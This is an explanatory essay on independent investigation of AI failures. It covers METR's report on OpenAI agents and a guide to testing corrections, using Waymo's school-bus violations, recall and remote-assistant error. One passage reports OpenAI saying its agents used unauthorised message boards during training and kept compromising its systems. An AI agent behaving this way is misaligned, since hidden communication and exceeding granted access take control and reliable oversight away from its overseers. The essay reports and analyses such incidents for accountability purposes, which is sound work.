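Wijk and colleagues already address much of this in the report. They write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admit that these concerns affected their judgement calls on drafting and redactions, but stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the model credits. They also say that OpenAI answered their questions openly and gave them more data on request, which greatly improved the report.

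Their defence is convincing for the questions they were allowed to answer, because they published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, explained how they had tested the data, and said where they were unsure. It is less convincing as a defence of the arrangement. Readers can allow for a sentence they can see has been removed, but they cannot estimate what an investigation of the training would have found.

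OpenAI has described some of what happened before and after the week that the team studied, and the public depends mostly on the company for that information. In a conference talk in August, OpenAI said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. It also published a report on the same day as the team's. The team had not seen that report beforehand and did not check its claims or those in the talk. OpenAI had drawn partly on the team's work, and both reports relied on OpenAI's records, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

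The NTSB also needed Ford's help in the BlueCruise investigations. But Ford did not choose the questions, and the NTSB could criticise the product's design as well as describe the crashes. An AI company could move closer to that arrangement without waiting for a law by agreeing, before any incident, that outside investigators will set the dates and questions. It could still remove trade secrets from the published report, provided a third party, such as a regulator, could read the full version and confirm that nothing important was missing.

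## Checking whether the correction worked

Checking whether a correction worked also tests the investigation, because identifying a cause implies a prediction that this kind of failure will stop if the makers change what caused it. If the failures continue, the investigators may have found the wrong cause or only one of several, or the programmers may have made the right change badly.

### From a cause to a test

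Raising the braking car's threshold to 27.75 m was meant to make up for its wait for a second short reading. To check that correction, or any other, a maker can take these steps:

1. State the expected effect before release. "At 15 m/s on a dry road, with accurate readings, the car stops before a stationary obstacle" can turn out to be false, whereas "better braking" hardly can.
2. Rerun the accident on the old version, to confirm that it fails again, and then on the new one. Then vary the speed, the readings and the surroundings, repeating each test if the program behaves partly at random.
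3. Look for new failures, starting with whatever the old design guarded against. The higher threshold makes the car brake sooner, so it may also brake more often for stray reflections.
4. Release the correction in stages, and record when each vehicle receives it. Until they all have it, the others provide a comparison on the same roads in the same weather.
5. Compare failures per encounter with the situation that triggers them, not failures per month.

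### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Georgia has similar rules, and an event in Atlanta first drew NHTSA's attention. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car approached a stopped bus from the side, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left past the bus's extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). According to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*, Waymo said that the bus partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car.

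The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of its own. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way. Step 3 is meant to catch this kind of side effect, in which an update to one part of a program makes an existing feature elsewhere dangerous.

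On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule. It installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November, so that cars would no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped. Testers should therefore also check whether corrected cars now block buses that need to move. If Waymo is right that the car in the Atlanta case did not detect the signals, this change alone would not have helped there. But Waymo told NHTSA that the release also contained other improvements around school buses.

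On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall, which is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owned all 3,067 cars and had finished updating them more than three weeks earlier, so none had to go to a garage. The recall report describes the validation of the new software only as "successful".

School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that in early December the district provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for further tests with two Waymo cars. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo described this work with the district as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data could help the program recognise buses it misses, but the defect Waymo had reported was a wrong prediction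 about what the bus would do. Testing that prediction requires traffic in which the car appears to be in the way.

### The violations that continued

On 20 November, the Austin district complained of five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says they came after Waymo said it had updated its software. But the installation did not finish until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old version. Without the version number for each car, the five cases are weak evidence that the correction had failed.

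That excuse does not apply to the event of 12 January 2026, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car, and there was no crash.

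The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, but this looks like a different failure from the one Waymo had corrected. The car stopped and waited, as it was meant to after the correction, and moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. The correction may have worked as designed without preventing the violation.

An investigator would need to know what the assistant could see, how clearly, and for how long. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The investigator would also need to know whether the car's own sensors had registered the stop arms and, if so, why one answer could overrule them. Requiring a second assistant to agree would help less than it seems to if both see the same poor image.

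*Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), sent to Waymo 40 days before this event, asked what part remote assistants played and what criteria they or the program used to decide that a car could proceed.

Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 14 January, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents identified in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's aim to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports".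 The query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

Waymo replied that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### Comparing rates before and after

Suppose a maker records 20 failures in 100,000 encounters before a correction and 6 in 60,000 afterwards. The rate has halved, from 20 to 10 per 100,000. But if the correction had changed nothing, each of the 26 failures would have had a 60,000/160,000, or 37.5%, chance of falling in the later period. That period would then contain about 10 of them on average, and the chance of its containing six or fewer is

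Σ C(26, k) × 0.375ᵏ × 0.625²⁶⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 6, or about 9%

This isn't strong evidence of an improvement, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 84% to a rise of 29%. If failures continued at 10 per 100,000, the maker would need about 100,000 later encounters to bring the 9% down to 5%.

The same figures are much more useful to the maker if it made a definite prediction. Suppose it had predicted that the correction would remove 90% of failures. If that were true, each of the 26 failures would have had only a 5.7% chance of falling in the later period, and the chance of six or more falling there would have been about 0.3%. The data can therefore show that the correction did much less than predicted, even though they cannot show whether it had any effect.

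The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If a car fails at the same bus stop on five mornings in one week, those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Makers also tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month will often be better whatever they do.

For Waymo's defect, comparing three periods would reduce that second problem. If the August release caused the violations and the November release corrected them, the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus should be low before August, high between the releases, and low again afterwards. Calculating those rates requires the number of encounters in each period. In its December letter, NHTSA asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. But a single total per car can't be divided among the three periods, so the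 agency would also need the date of each encounter.

### What the school-bus counts can show

Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Education Week (2026), put the number of school bus encounters at "thousands" a week. That figure is too vague for converting the incident counts into rates, and the counts measure different things.

| Count | Number | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's recall report | 12 | Citations tied to the defect, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
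| Austin school district | 19 | Violations it had documented by late November 2025 |
| NHTSA's summary for the recall query | 8 | Citations from the Austin district |

In November 2026, Reuters still gave the figure of 19 for Austin. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA email of 24 November 2025, already cites 19, so the number leaves out the three 2026 cases described above. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency keeps its own total confidential.

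Even if most incidents came after the correction, it could still have made them much less frequent. According to Waymo, the defective release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete. The query opened nearly a year later, after roughly 35 more school weeks. If the cars had caused two incidents per school week before the correction and 0.6 after it, a 70% reduction, there would have been 18 incidents before and 21 after.

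If the rate had not changed, about 80% of incidents would have come afterwards, and a share of 90% would mean that the rate had more than doubled. Any of these shares could be described as "a majority". The figures assume that the cars met the same number of buses each school week and that NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query. If Waymo's cars met more buses as its service grew, the same share would imply a larger improvement. The count does show that the November software did not stop the violations altogether.

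Waymo has received no citations since March, a period that includes about 20 school weeks after excluding the summer holidays. At the previous autumn's pace of 12 citations in seven weeks, the company would have received more than 30. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, but a change in how districts detect violations or issue tickets could.

However, a record that starts in March is weak evidence about software installed in November. If Waymo was still receiving citations until March, later changes may explain more of the improvement. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo wants further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. The request is reasonable, because the remedy NHTSA is examining may have changed several times since November 2025.

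Waymo also told Axios that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. This could be true even if the correction failed, because human drivers often pass stopped buses too, as they did on 12 January. The comparison helps people decide whether the cars should be on the road, but it doesn't show whether the investigators found the cause.

### When to reopen the causal analysis

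When a failure recurs, it is tempting to correct the latest case and carry on. That is reasonable if the investigators can show that the original finding still holds, for instance because the car that failed had never received the update. They should reopen the analysis if:

- a corrected vehicle fails again, and a replay shows the same mechanism at work;
- the same hazard arises in a different way;
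- the rate does not fall by roughly the amount predicted;
- the correction creates a new failure that needs its own correction.

The event of 12 January meets the second condition. Making cars more patient around buses would not address a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The analysts would have to return to the control structure, which should include the assistants, the screens they use, and the rules for when a car obeys an assistant.

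In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that Waymo has repeatedly settled for quick corrections. His example is a June 2026 recall over cars that drove into closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo knew of one such event on 11 April and five on 19 April. It restricted freeway driving, then replaced that restriction with narrower measures, such as avoiding mapped construction zones. Seven more events followed on 18 May, and Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day. Koopman thinks that after the first event, a company that put safety first would have begun a thorough investigation and considered suspending operations.

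After a failure, a maker can often temporarily narrow the operating domain instead of suspending the whole service. Suspending it after every failure would be excessive, particularly if its cars crash less often than human drivers. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy for the construction-zone defect. The Austin school district demanded a similar restriction in November 2025, telling Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo disagreed, School Transportation News reports.

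Waymo would have lost a large part of its working day by giving up those hours. A smaller restriction, such as routing cars away from known bus stops at pick-up times, might have removed most of the risk while engineers tested the correction with safety drivers on the same routes. Waymo could then have lifted the restriction one area at a time, once its cars had met enough buses in each area to test its prediction.
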